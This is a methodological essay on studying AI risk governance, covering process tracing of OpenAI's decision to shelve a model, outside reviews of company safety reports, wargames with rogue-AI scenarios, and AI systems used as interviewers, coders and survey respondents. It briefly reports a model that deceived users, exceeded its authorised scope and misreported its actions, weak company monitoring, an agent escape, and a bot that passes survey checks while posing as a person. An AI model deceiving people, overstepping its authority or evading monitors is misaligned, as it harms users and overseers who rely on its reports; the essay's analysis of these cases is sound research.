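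Documents are a poor substitute for this kind of observation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, two fields whose members often disagree about which risks matter most. They classified 95.4% of the papers with an available text as "disengaged" from the other field. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field. A paper that improves a fairness measure without mentioning extinction would get that score even if its author hadn't refused anything. To learn whether people avoid the other field on purpose, researchers have to spend time with them, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also say that questions about the two communities need anthropologists and sociologists.

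Ethnography inside a frontier AI company would be even more valuable, because it could record doubts that staff raise before a release and then drop. But it would be slow and hard to repeat. Staff might behave differently while being observed, and an observer who has spent a year with a team may find it hard to criticise them. Dated field notes that a second researcher can read give some protection against both problems.

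### Employees' signatures

Employees sometimes make their views public without a researcher asking. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

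The number does not measure staff opinion on its own, because the share depends on how many people the organisers asked, and the published statement does not give that figure.

| Employees asked | Share who signed |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 23% |
| 15,000 | 8% |

Even an accurate figure would measure only the share of employees who signed. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, missed the email, feared for their jobs or considered the statement too weak. Some who signed may have done so because their boss did. Without information about people's reasons, a 23% signing rate is compatible with almost any level of support. It's also unclear whom to count in the denominator, since the signatories include people at Google and Meta, where most employees have nothing to do with frontier models.

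People who signed the statement supported having the ability to slow down, but they may not want to slow down yet. The signatories' comments show how far their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and called for coordination to slow it down, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge about the "possible need" for coordination. Only 76 signatories, or 6.5%, left a comment, and they probably feel more strongly than the rest.

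The statement is still useful as data in other ways. It shows that senior people at several competing companies will say publicly that competition stops each company from slowing down alone, so a company can no longer claim that only outsiders believe this. A researcher could compare signing rates between research teams of known size, or follow signatories to see whether they are more likely to resign. But to find out what employees think, a researcher needs to anonymously survey a random sample from the staff list, which only the companies have.

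### Tracing one decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. A statistical comparison can't establish whether this was the real reason, because there is only one such decision. Process tracing is a method for such cases. The researcher lists rival explanations, asks how likely each makes every piece of evidence, and shifts belief towards the explanations that made the evidence more likely:

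new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under A / probability of the evidence under B)

At least three explanations are worth testing. OpenAI may have shelved the model because of its test results and would have released it if it had passed (safety). The model may not have been worth releasing, and safety was a respectable excuse (weak product). Or OpenAI may have wanted to be seen holding a model back after the Hugging Face incident and that month's public warnings, and so treated results it would once have tolerated as a reason to stop (reputation).

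Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done. This counts against the explanation that OpenAI cancelled the model because it was a weak product, since a company would be unlikely to announce that its newest model deceives people if the product were merely dull. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which also counts against that explanation. However, OpenAI had launched three other models that month, so it could drop a fourth more easily. The probabilities in the table are rough judgements meant to illustrate the method.

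| Evidence | Safety | Weak product | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI named specific, embarrassing failures | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| People expected a major improvement | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| OpenAI had just launched three other models | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| All three together | 19% | 3% | 14% |

The last row is the product of the others. Someone who starts out thinking the three explanations are equally likely should end up assigning 52% to safety, 9% to the weak product and 39% to reputation. Doubling the 20% in the first row would still leave safety three times as likely as the weak product. But the evidence barely distinguishes safety from reputation, because a company that cares about its reputation would behave almost exactly like one that cares about safety.

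Other facts are weaker evidence than they seem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. That gave OpenAI a reason to release an impressive product and a reason to avoid a scandal, so it doesn't strongly favour any of the explanations. The number of outlets that ran the story adds little, because most of their accounts go back to one Wall Street Journal report and Jain's statement, and counting the same evidence several times would create false certainty.

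Evidence from inside the company could separate the explanations. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If the group advised against release before the leadership had discussed publicity, the safety explanation becomes much more likely. If the group supported release and the leadership cancelled it anyway, the safety explanation becomes doubtful. In process tracing, a "hoop test" is a requirement that an explanation must meet to survive. For the safety explanation to survive, there must be test results from before the decision that fell below a standard OpenAI had already set. Such results wouldn't prove the explanation, since they might not have been the reason for the decision. A "smoking gun", such as minutes in which executives argue for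 the release and lose to the safety staff, would come close to proving it, though the absence of such evidence would barely weaken it.

An interviewer could also ask about the order of events. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it. The interviewer could ask whether GPT-6.1 Astra went through the same evaluation and passed. If it did, either the standard for release was stricter than the one for internal use or the problems appeared later, and the researcher would look for different records in each case.

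The explanations may also be true together. OpenAI could now be enforcing its standards because it fears another scandal. A researcher should then ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. Would OpenAI have released the model if its test results had been better? Would it have shelved the model if it had gotten the same results a year earlier? These questions have separate answers, so asking "was it really about safety?" wrongly treats them as one.

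### Access and independence

Some outsiders see internal evidence. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even the most careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

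A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing gaps in its monitoring could help someone exploit them. But whatever the reason, companies are unlikely to omit information at random, so assessments based only on public documents probably make them look better than they are, at least where the details are embarrassing or dangerous.

Evaluators with inside access have a reason to be gentle if they depend on the company's goodwill for their next review, and the company still chooses which documents to show them. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated commits a company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Researchers without inside access can have ties to companies too. Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in the ranking. Because the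 paper discloses this and prints the reasoning behind each score, readers can check whether G42 got generous treatment, but they have to trust METR's account of its confidential examples.

METR has found some ways to reduce the problem. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted report and commented on what Anthropic would remove from the public version. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. When METR (2026) updated its review of another Anthropic report, it published both versions so that readers can see what changed, and recommended the original.

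Researchers could also assess a company twice. They would first publish a judgement based only on public documents, then get access to the company and publish a second, explaining the difference as far as confidentiality allows. After a few such pairs, readers would know roughly how much private evidence tends to change an assessment, and could allow for that when judging companies that don't give researchers access. Before access begins, the researchers and the company should agree on who can delete what, and that the researchers may disclose that something is missing.

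## Rehearsing AI decisions in simulation exercises

Some of the decisions that matter most for existential risk are rare or secret, and others have not arisen yet. No president has had to decide, for example, whether to cut off power stations and data centres because AI agents have spread through them, so even full access to a government's records would not show researchers how it would respond. Researchers can instead use simulation exercises, in which they watch people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis. Military planners call these exercises wargames. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes a lighter version, the tabletop exercise, in which small groups work through a complex scenario under time pressure.

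RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of tabletop exercises about artificial general intelligence. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that the government is unlikely to prepare for this technology mainly by making policy in advance, because nobody knows what form its effects will take. They expect policy to develop through crises. A rehearsal is a cheap way to find out what officials would lack in a crisis.

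### The steps of an exercise

The organisers first write a scenario. Robot Insurgency is set 12 to 18 months in the future, after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The government doesn't know who did it. The organisers then assign roles. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and 10 to 16 people play the other senior officials who advise the president on national security. Players represent their departments' interests but don't imitate anyone who has held the post in real life.

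An expert then briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options drafted by their fictional staff, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In many games, a referee decides what each move leads to. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the agents appear in the second turn regardless of what the players did in the first. This makes runs easier to compare and removes the referee's influence, but players never find out whether their plan would have worked.

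Note-takers record the discussion, and players look back at their first decisions in a debriefing at the end. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from different runs. The note-takers also record needs that players imply but don't state. This is a form of coding, and the report gives no measure of whether two note-takers would record the same needs.

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Their main result is that players needed to know who was behind the attack. This is unsurprising, because the scenario withheld that information and the facilitator invited players to discuss it. A more interesting result is that the players' preferred responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise forces to prevent a move against Taiwan, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted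 China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government that guessed wrong could therefore make the right response impossible. In one run, players also realised that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet connections they were relying on to coordinate their response.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising simulates the race to build AI that transforms the world. Players play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It began in 2018 as free-form role play, and its designers gave it firmer rules the following year. They offer it mainly as training for present and future decision-makers.

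After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races between teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep robust. Companies and governments struggled to align their interests, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

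These patterns come from the experience of people who helped run the games, and the rules may have produced some of the patterns. If the rules let a team catch up by stealing a rival's model, for example, cybersecurity will matter in most games. Every team also starts out wanting to build transformative AI, so the game can show how a race might go wrong but not whether governments would choose to race. The facilitators could make the patterns easier to judge by counting how many games each one occurred in and how many it could have occurred in. They could also change one rule and see which patterns disappear.

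### Exploring and experimenting

Robot Insurgency and Intelligence Rising are exploratory exercises, which aim to train players or discover problems and options. An experimental game instead tests whether one condition changes decisions, so organisers run many games and vary that condition at random. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, recommends experimental wargames for studying AI in nuclear decisions. It thinks subtle changes, such as less time to decide or more confidence in predictions, may matter more than fully autonomous "killer robots".

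Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran an experimental game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faces a swarm of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether a team's briefing described the weapon's accuracy as higher or lower and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire has caused Chinese casualties. For this move, the researchers randomly varied whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo.

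China's attitude affected what the experts chose. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect, but the experiment could have detected only a very large one. If the teams were split evenly, with 24 in each group, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was 0.82 standard deviations by Lehr's rule, or about 41 percentage points for an action that half the teams choose. If accuracy had changed the decision of one team in four, the result would probably not have been significant.

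Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models play the teams. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. These counts overstate the agreement, because with 48 human games and 80 simulated ones per model, the comparison would often miss gaps smaller than about 26 percentage points. The models' discussions had a "farcical harmony", with simulated players rarely disagreeing. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

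All three models are now outdated, but the experiment's design remains much more useful than its results about them, because a researcher can put a current model through the same game and compare it with the same 48 human teams. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) finds that newer models' reasoning in simulated nuclear crises resembles human strategic thinking in some respects and differs from it in others. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed neighbours, and say that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

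### One game is one observation

Suppose 60 people play a crisis game in six groups of ten, and four of the groups decide to shut down the power grid. Each group made a single decision, so the study has six independent outcomes, four of which were shutdowns. Reporting that 40 of 60 people chose a shutdown would be misleading, because one forceful player may have persuaded the other nine, who might have decided differently in another group.

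For 40 out of 60, the Wilson interval from the section on interviews runs from 54% to 77%, which would suggest that most such groups choose a shutdown. For four out of six, it runs from 30% to 90%, so the true share could easily be a minority. Even the wider interval assumes that the groups are a random sample of those that might face the decision.

If the organisers instead give every player a private questionnaire, the answers contain more information than six group decisions but less than 60 separate interviews, because people who have just argued with each other tend to think alike. The design effect is then:

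design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of players per game, and r is the correlation between the answers of players in the same game. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, and the 60 answers carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. If r is 1, as it is for a joint decision, they carry only as much as six.

Additional turns also don't provide independent observations, because a team's first move partly predicts its second. In the experts' games, teams that took aggressive action in the first move had a 94% chance of doing so in the second, compared with 65% for teams that had taken steps to calm the crisis.

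Six games are also too few for an experiment. Suppose three groups have a crisis plan and three don't, and only the three without a plan choose a shutdown. Even if the plan made no difference, three shutdowns would all fall in the groups without a plan by chance one time in 20, and all in the groups with a plan just as often. The chance of a split this extreme in either direction is therefore 10%, so no result from six games can meet the usual 5% threshold. With eight games, a perfect split would meet it.

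The number of participants can make an exercise look much larger than it is, as the table shows. The table includes RAND's exercises on an AI-designed virus, from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), and three European exercises, from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

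| Exercise | People | Games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 | 48 | Experiment |
| Shenk and colleagues | 119 | 10 | Exploration |
| Smith and colleagues | 50 | 4 | Exploration |
| Shamir and colleagues | 45 to 60 | 3 | Exploration |

RAND has the resources for larger experiments. It had already run 52 exercises when it published its first report on the series, according to Girven, who works on them. These covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six runs each. RAND could still compare groups across scenarios by varying the same condition in all of them, for instance by giving a written crisis plan to a random half of the groups. With 26 groups in each half, the comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 39 percentage points. Smith and colleagues already intend to give some future players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Those games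 will be an experiment if they choose at random which groups get it.

### Who shapes the result

Scenario writers decide much of what players will discuss. In the European exercises, officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. A main issue in the discussion was how hard it is for a state to act against a company it has backed. The writers had put that difficulty into the scenario, so its appearance in the discussion is weak evidence of how often real governments will face it. Where a referee decides outcomes, they also depend on the referee's own theory of AI. Organisers could have two referees judge the same moves separately and report how often they agree.

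Players also don't face the real consequences of their decisions. Robot Insurgency's players considered attacking the AI with electromagnetic pulse weapons, but doing so in the game would not have cut off anyone's electricity, killed a patient or lost anyone an election. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that the more abstract a simulation is, the less moral judgement players may bring to it. The lack of consequences could make players too bold, though officials may be more cautious in front of colleagues than they would be in private. More vivid scenarios may help, but it would be hard to show that they help enough.

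Organisers usually choose players who are available. RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, then added people whom others had recommended or who had shown an interest in the subject. A real crisis would also involve officials who had never thought about AI. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. That run is poor evidence of what a president's advisers would do, though it may have produced good ideas.

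Experienced officials may steer exercises towards their existing aims. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2021) warns that policymakers who take part in exercises routinely learn to do this. It designed one exercise to help European Union diplomats confront a taboo subject, then found that they had wanted an excuse to raise it. Making colleagues compete against one another was supposed to prevent such steering, but it also reinforced old biases.

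A rehearsal can also make its own scenario seem more likely. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat, as they have done with predictions of cyber disaster for thirty years. He is right that rehearsing a disaster doesn't make it more probable, so evidence of the danger has to come from elsewhere, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in August 2026. But his objection doesn't count against preparing, just as people hold fire drills without knowing the chance of a fire.

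### Finding options and showing that they help

Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as preparedness rather than prediction. On this view, most of the objections above don't apply, since one group is enough to discover an option or a misunderstanding. If a single team notices that it has no secure way to call its allies, officials can check whether that is true, regardless of how typical the team was. The European exercises produced two findings that a minister could act on even while doubting that FlowGPT will ever exist. Players argued about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also found that their national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks.

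This defence works for lists of problems and options but not for rankings. Shenk and colleagues report that players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. In their scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus started a pandemic. Players facing a cyberattack would presumably have ranked something else first, so a government shouldn't use such a ranking to divide its budget.

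Players' own opinions can't show whether exercises improve later decisions, because people who have spent two absorbing hours in a simulated crisis will tend to say they learned something. A better test would randomly assign crisis teams from ministries and regulators to take part in an exercise now or a year later. After six months, all the teams would face a different simulated crisis, and assessors who didn't know which teams had practised would score their decisions. The assessors might record how long a team took to contact the AI developer, or whether it considered a second explanation before retaliating. By Lehr's rule, detecting an improvement of 0.8 standard deviations would take 25 teams per group, about as many games as RAND has already run. Detecting a modest improvement of 0.4 would take 100 per group.

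Such a trial would still test exercises with another exercise, whereas real incidents provide a harder but messier test. Researchers could list what players said they needed, then check a year later how much of it exists in the ministries that took part and in similar ones still waiting their turn. When an AI incident occurs, they could compare how quickly the two groups recognised it and whom they called. The comparison would mean little without the lottery, because the ministries that volunteer for an exercise are probably the ones already preparing for an AI crisis.

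## Using AI systems as interviewers, coders and stand-in respondents

Researchers use AI systems to interview people, code what people have said, and answer survey questions. Language models also took the place of human players in Lamparth and colleagues' crisis game. A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly, so researchers need to test it on each one.

| What the AI system does | What to compare it with |
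|---|---|
| Interviews people | What similar people, chosen at random, tell a human interviewer |
| Codes text | The labels that two people independently give the same text |
| Stands in for people | The full spread of real answers to a question the model has never seen |
| Answers for itself | The same model's answers to other wordings of the question |

### Interviews at scale

Anthropic has built a version of Claude that interviews people in writing. Researchers give it a goal and edit the questions it drafts, then it conducts the interviews and asks follow-up questions. Anthropic (2025) tried it on 1,250 professionals from platforms that pay people for small online tasks: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 creative workers and 125 scientists. (These are the interviews in which Li, and later Wen and Li, identified some participants.) The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes, compared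 with 40 to 60 for Field and colleagues' interviews. In the general group, 86% said AI saved them time, and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future.

Almost all participants (97.6%) rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or more out of 7. This shows that people will accept an AI interviewer, but not that they gave it accurate answers. For example, 65% said AI mainly helped with tasks at work rather than doing them, while helping made up 47% of tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude use. The samples differ, and one figure counts people while the other counts tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own habits. Checking this would require interviews and usage records from the same people.

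Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports a much larger study. For one week in December 2025, the company invited Claude users to an interview, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. Claude rated 67% of them as positive about AI, meaning 5 or more on a scale from 1 to 7. The other 33% appear as negative in a regional chart, though some presumably got the neutral rating of 4. Existential risk came up in 6.7% of interviews, making it the 13th most common concern, far behind unreliability (26.7%) and jobs and the economy (22.3%).

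A study this large can find rare views. If one person in a thousand holds a view, 25 interviews will miss it 97.5% of the time, while 80,000 will include about 80 people who can explain it. But size does not make the sample representative, because everyone interviewed had chosen to use Claude and then to talk about it.

A YouGov poll of 51,993 Americans from the same weeks, commissioned by Anthropic (2026), helps to interpret the percentages. In the poll, 64% were worried about job loss, while only 24.6% of North Americans in the interviews raised jobs or the economy. Optimism among Claude users probably explains only part of the gap, because 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day also told YouGov they were worried. The question format probably explains most of the remaining 29 points. YouGov's respondents went through a list of 20 possible harms, while the interviewees had to think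 of their own. For the same reason, the 6.7% measures how many people bring up existential risk unprompted, after describing what they want from AI, and many more might say they were worried if an interviewer asked.

### A company that interviews its own users

Claude conducted these interviews, so participants who criticised it were criticising their interviewer. They might have been politer than usual, or franker than they would be with a stranger who could look shocked. Anthropic acknowledges that knowing the interviewer was an AI could have changed people's answers. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign participants to a human or an AI interviewer, with both typing and using the same topic guide.

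The other problem is that one company chose the questions, invited the participants, classified their answers and picked the quotations. Using a human interviewer would not solve this. People who tried Claude and gave it up, or who avoid AI altogether, had no chance to take part. Anthropic's privacy notice for the December interviews also lists improving its models and services as a use for the answers, alongside research. For sessions after March 2026, Anthropic may combine answers with summaries of how people use Claude. That could provide the missing check on self-reports, though it may also make some people more guarded.

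Anthropic has let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR use some of its data to run their own studies of Claude use, which it believes is a first for an AI company. It could also let an outside team write the interview questions and draw a sample that includes former users.

### Checking a model that codes text

Reading 80,508 transcripts would take a small team years, so Anthropic had Claude sort them. Before relying on a model as a coder, researchers should write coding rules, refine them on one batch of texts and then freeze them. Two people then independently code a new random sample, which the model also codes. The sample has to be new because the researchers adjusted the rules to fit the first batch. The two people shouldn't see the model's labels, because they might simply accept them. *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research* (Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists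 this tendency, known as automation bias, among social scientists' concerns about AI.

*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) used a model to sort 4,790 software engineering papers into 22 problem areas. On a check of 88 papers, the two human coders agreed with each other 65.9% of the time. The model agreed with one of them on 67.0% of the papers and with the other on 81.8%, so it agreed with each coder at least as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good result for the model, but the categories look unreliable because two careful people disagreed on about a third of the papers.

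Saghi and colleagues also had a model code 656 answers from a survey of researchers, this time without human coders. When the same model recoded 150 of the answers, it gave 147 of them (98%) the same label. They rightly call this self-consistency rather than accuracy, because a model that always mislabeled complaints about workload as complaints about AI would get the same score.

When two people code the same texts, their disagreements show which rules are vague. Coding with a single model doesn't produce these disagreements, and the model may repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so a larger sample doesn't help. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude may also interpret remarks about itself too favorably. In a separate study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic compared the model with human raters and found agreement between 84.3% and 93.9%, depending on the category. Reporting agreement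 by category is good practice, but even very high agreement can hide a large error in a rare category.

Suppose that 4% of interviewees really raise existential risk, and that the model catches 80% of them (the hit rate) but also wrongly flags 3% of everyone else (the false alarm rate). It is then right about 96% of the transcripts, yet it reports a share of 6.1%, half as much again as the true one. If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the figure:

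true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

With these invented error rates, a reported 6.7% would mean a true share of 4.8%. A random check of 350 transcripts would include only about 23 that the model had flagged, which is too few to estimate the error rates well. For rare codes, human coders should read extra flagged transcripts and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

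Results also depend on how a code is defined. In the large study, 27% named unreliability when Claude asked about their concerns, but 37% discussed it somewhere in the interview. Confidence intervals don't account for any of these problems. Anthropic published averages with 95% intervals when it used a Claude classifier to infer from the interviews how much more productive AI had made people. Such intervals normally reflect chance in who took part, not the classifier's errors.

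### Matching the average and missing the spread

Researchers create synthetic respondents by prompting a model to answer as a particular person would, such as a 60-year-old nurse from Ohio. They then often compare the average answer with a real survey's, which can be badly misleading because two sets of answers can have the same average but be spread very differently. For example, if people rate from 1 to 5 how fast AI development should go, and half choose 1 while half choose 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average exactly even though no real respondent chose 3.

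| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Answer 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Answer 5 | 50% | 0% |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0 |

The real public is split evenly between two opposing answers, while the synthetic respondents all choose a third. A better measure adds up the absolute differences between the two columns of answers and halves the total. Here that is (50 + 100 + 50) / 2, or 100%, so the two distributions don't overlap.

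Matching the distribution isn't always enough either. If half the respondents chose 1 and half chose 5, a model that swapped their answers would match the distribution exactly but get every individual prediction wrong. That wouldn't affect a national total, but it would make any claim about which groups want AI to slow down unreliable.

Too little variation among synthetic respondents also leads researchers to run experiments that are too small. If the synthetic responses have half the standard deviation of real ones, a researcher who uses them to set the sample size by Lehr's rule will recruit a quarter of the participants needed.

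*Simulating Public Opinion* describes an earlier test based on American opinion polls, in which language models' answers poorly matched the views of 60 demographic groups. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match, but only modestly. The paper argues that demographic traits reveal too little about a person, so it adds moral and other attitudes to the simulated people's profiles. This may well improve accuracy, but simulation saves much less work if researchers must first survey people about their attitudes.

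A model's training data may also include the results of a published poll, in which case the model is reproducing them rather than predicting them. The safest test is to record the model's predictions before running a poll, then compare them with the results. Researchers should also check whether the model does better than a guess that nothing has changed since the last poll. On Pew's question about excitement and concern, that guess would have been within two points every year since 2023, so a model could look accurate just by repeating the previous result. Quinnipiac's question about daily life would be a much harder test, because the negative share rose by 11 points in a year.

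### Agents that speak for one person

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that each represent one real person. They recruited 746 Americans through Prolific to divide a budget among four priorities within an AI safety topic, such as privacy. Each participant went through three procedures in random order and rated each one from 1 to 10.

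| Procedure | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The participant joins a discussion with four AI agents that play other people | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the participant, then argues for them in the discussion | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviews the participant and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

According to the abstract, agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly, which is the highest of three possible figures. They recovered a little over half in the ratings above and 40% in ratings that people gave during the procedures. Agents recovered 82% of the fairness gap.

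These results compare how people felt about the procedures. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but the results don't show whether the agents took the positions that their people would have taken. This matters because participants who joined the discussion themselves moved an average of 15.4% of their budget to different priorities, and an interview done beforehand can't show which way someone would have moved. Anthis and colleagues could test this by having people discuss a topic, running agents based on those people's earlier interviews through the same discussion, and comparing the budgets that each person and agent end up supporting. It would also help to include more people in each discussion, since even the "direct" one had only one human.

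In 5,947 further discussions between agents representing simulated people, agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write at length or be less cooperative. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct an agent would therefore have more influence. In an earlier trial with open-ended policies, the agents agreed at the earliest possible point, much like the simulated players in Lamparth and colleagues' game, so the team switched to budgets to force a conflict. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, and the evidence doesn't support going further.

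### What 241 models say about extinction

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked models to give their own answers instead of a person's. In November 2026, he asked 241 language models from 33 developers one of Grace and colleagues' extinction questions, word for word. He asked each model five times and averaged its answers.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
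|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0 to 70% | 3.5 to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models' answers vary much less than the researchers' and don't match their median or mean either. Averaging five answers from each model hides some of its variation, but Kauk's reliability figures suggest that single answers would still have a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Someone who used the models' spread to plan a survey of researchers would recruit about one twenty-fifth of the people needed.

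Similar answers from 241 models are weaker evidence that the risk is about 10% than similar answers from 241 independent sources would be. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to such surveys, experts or researchers. Developers also train models to answer sensitive questions in certain ways, and many of the 241 are versions of one another. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of just 0.1, all 241 answers would carry about as much information as ten independent estimates. The spread of the answers also wouldn't reveal an error that all the models share.

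The figure also depends on which models were in the online catalogue Kauk used. A developer with ten models in it counts ten times, however few people use them. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk treats price as a rough sign of capability and raises the possibility that more capable models have better information about what they can do, but says the data don't show this. Differences in training could produce the same pattern.

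The study is more useful as a measure of what chatbots tell people who ask about extinction. Those people will probably get a figure near 10%, with no sign that researchers' answers range from 0 to over 70%. The queries cost about $35 in total, so the study is cheap to repeat. The next round should vary the question, because Kauk used a single English prompt. In the survey of the public described earlier, estimates were far lower when people answered in the form "1 in X". If the models' answers also fall sharply in that format, the 10% reflects the wording as much as any stable position.

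### AI programs that fill in surveys

AI systems can also answer surveys without the researcher's knowledge. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes online surveys while posing as a person with a given age, education and income. Pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a certain answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. Its answers were also consistent with one another, so a pollster could not have caught it by looking for contradictions.

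Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. The race was so close that 10 to 52 false respondents, depending on the poll, would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. In a poll of 1,600 people, 50 false respondents who all gave the same answer would raise that answer's share by at most 3 points. Like careless answers, false respondents would do little harm to broad findings about concern over AI but could ruin an estimate of how many people hold a rare view.

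The risk also depends on how respondents are recruited. Westwood considers surveys that anyone can join the most vulnerable, and polls that dial random telephone numbers or write to random addresses probably immune. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an openly advertised survey that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. By the fourth week the total was 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Random recruitment prevents a stranger from enrolling hundreds of fake respondents, though a genuine member of an online panel could still have an AI agent fill in the questionnaire.

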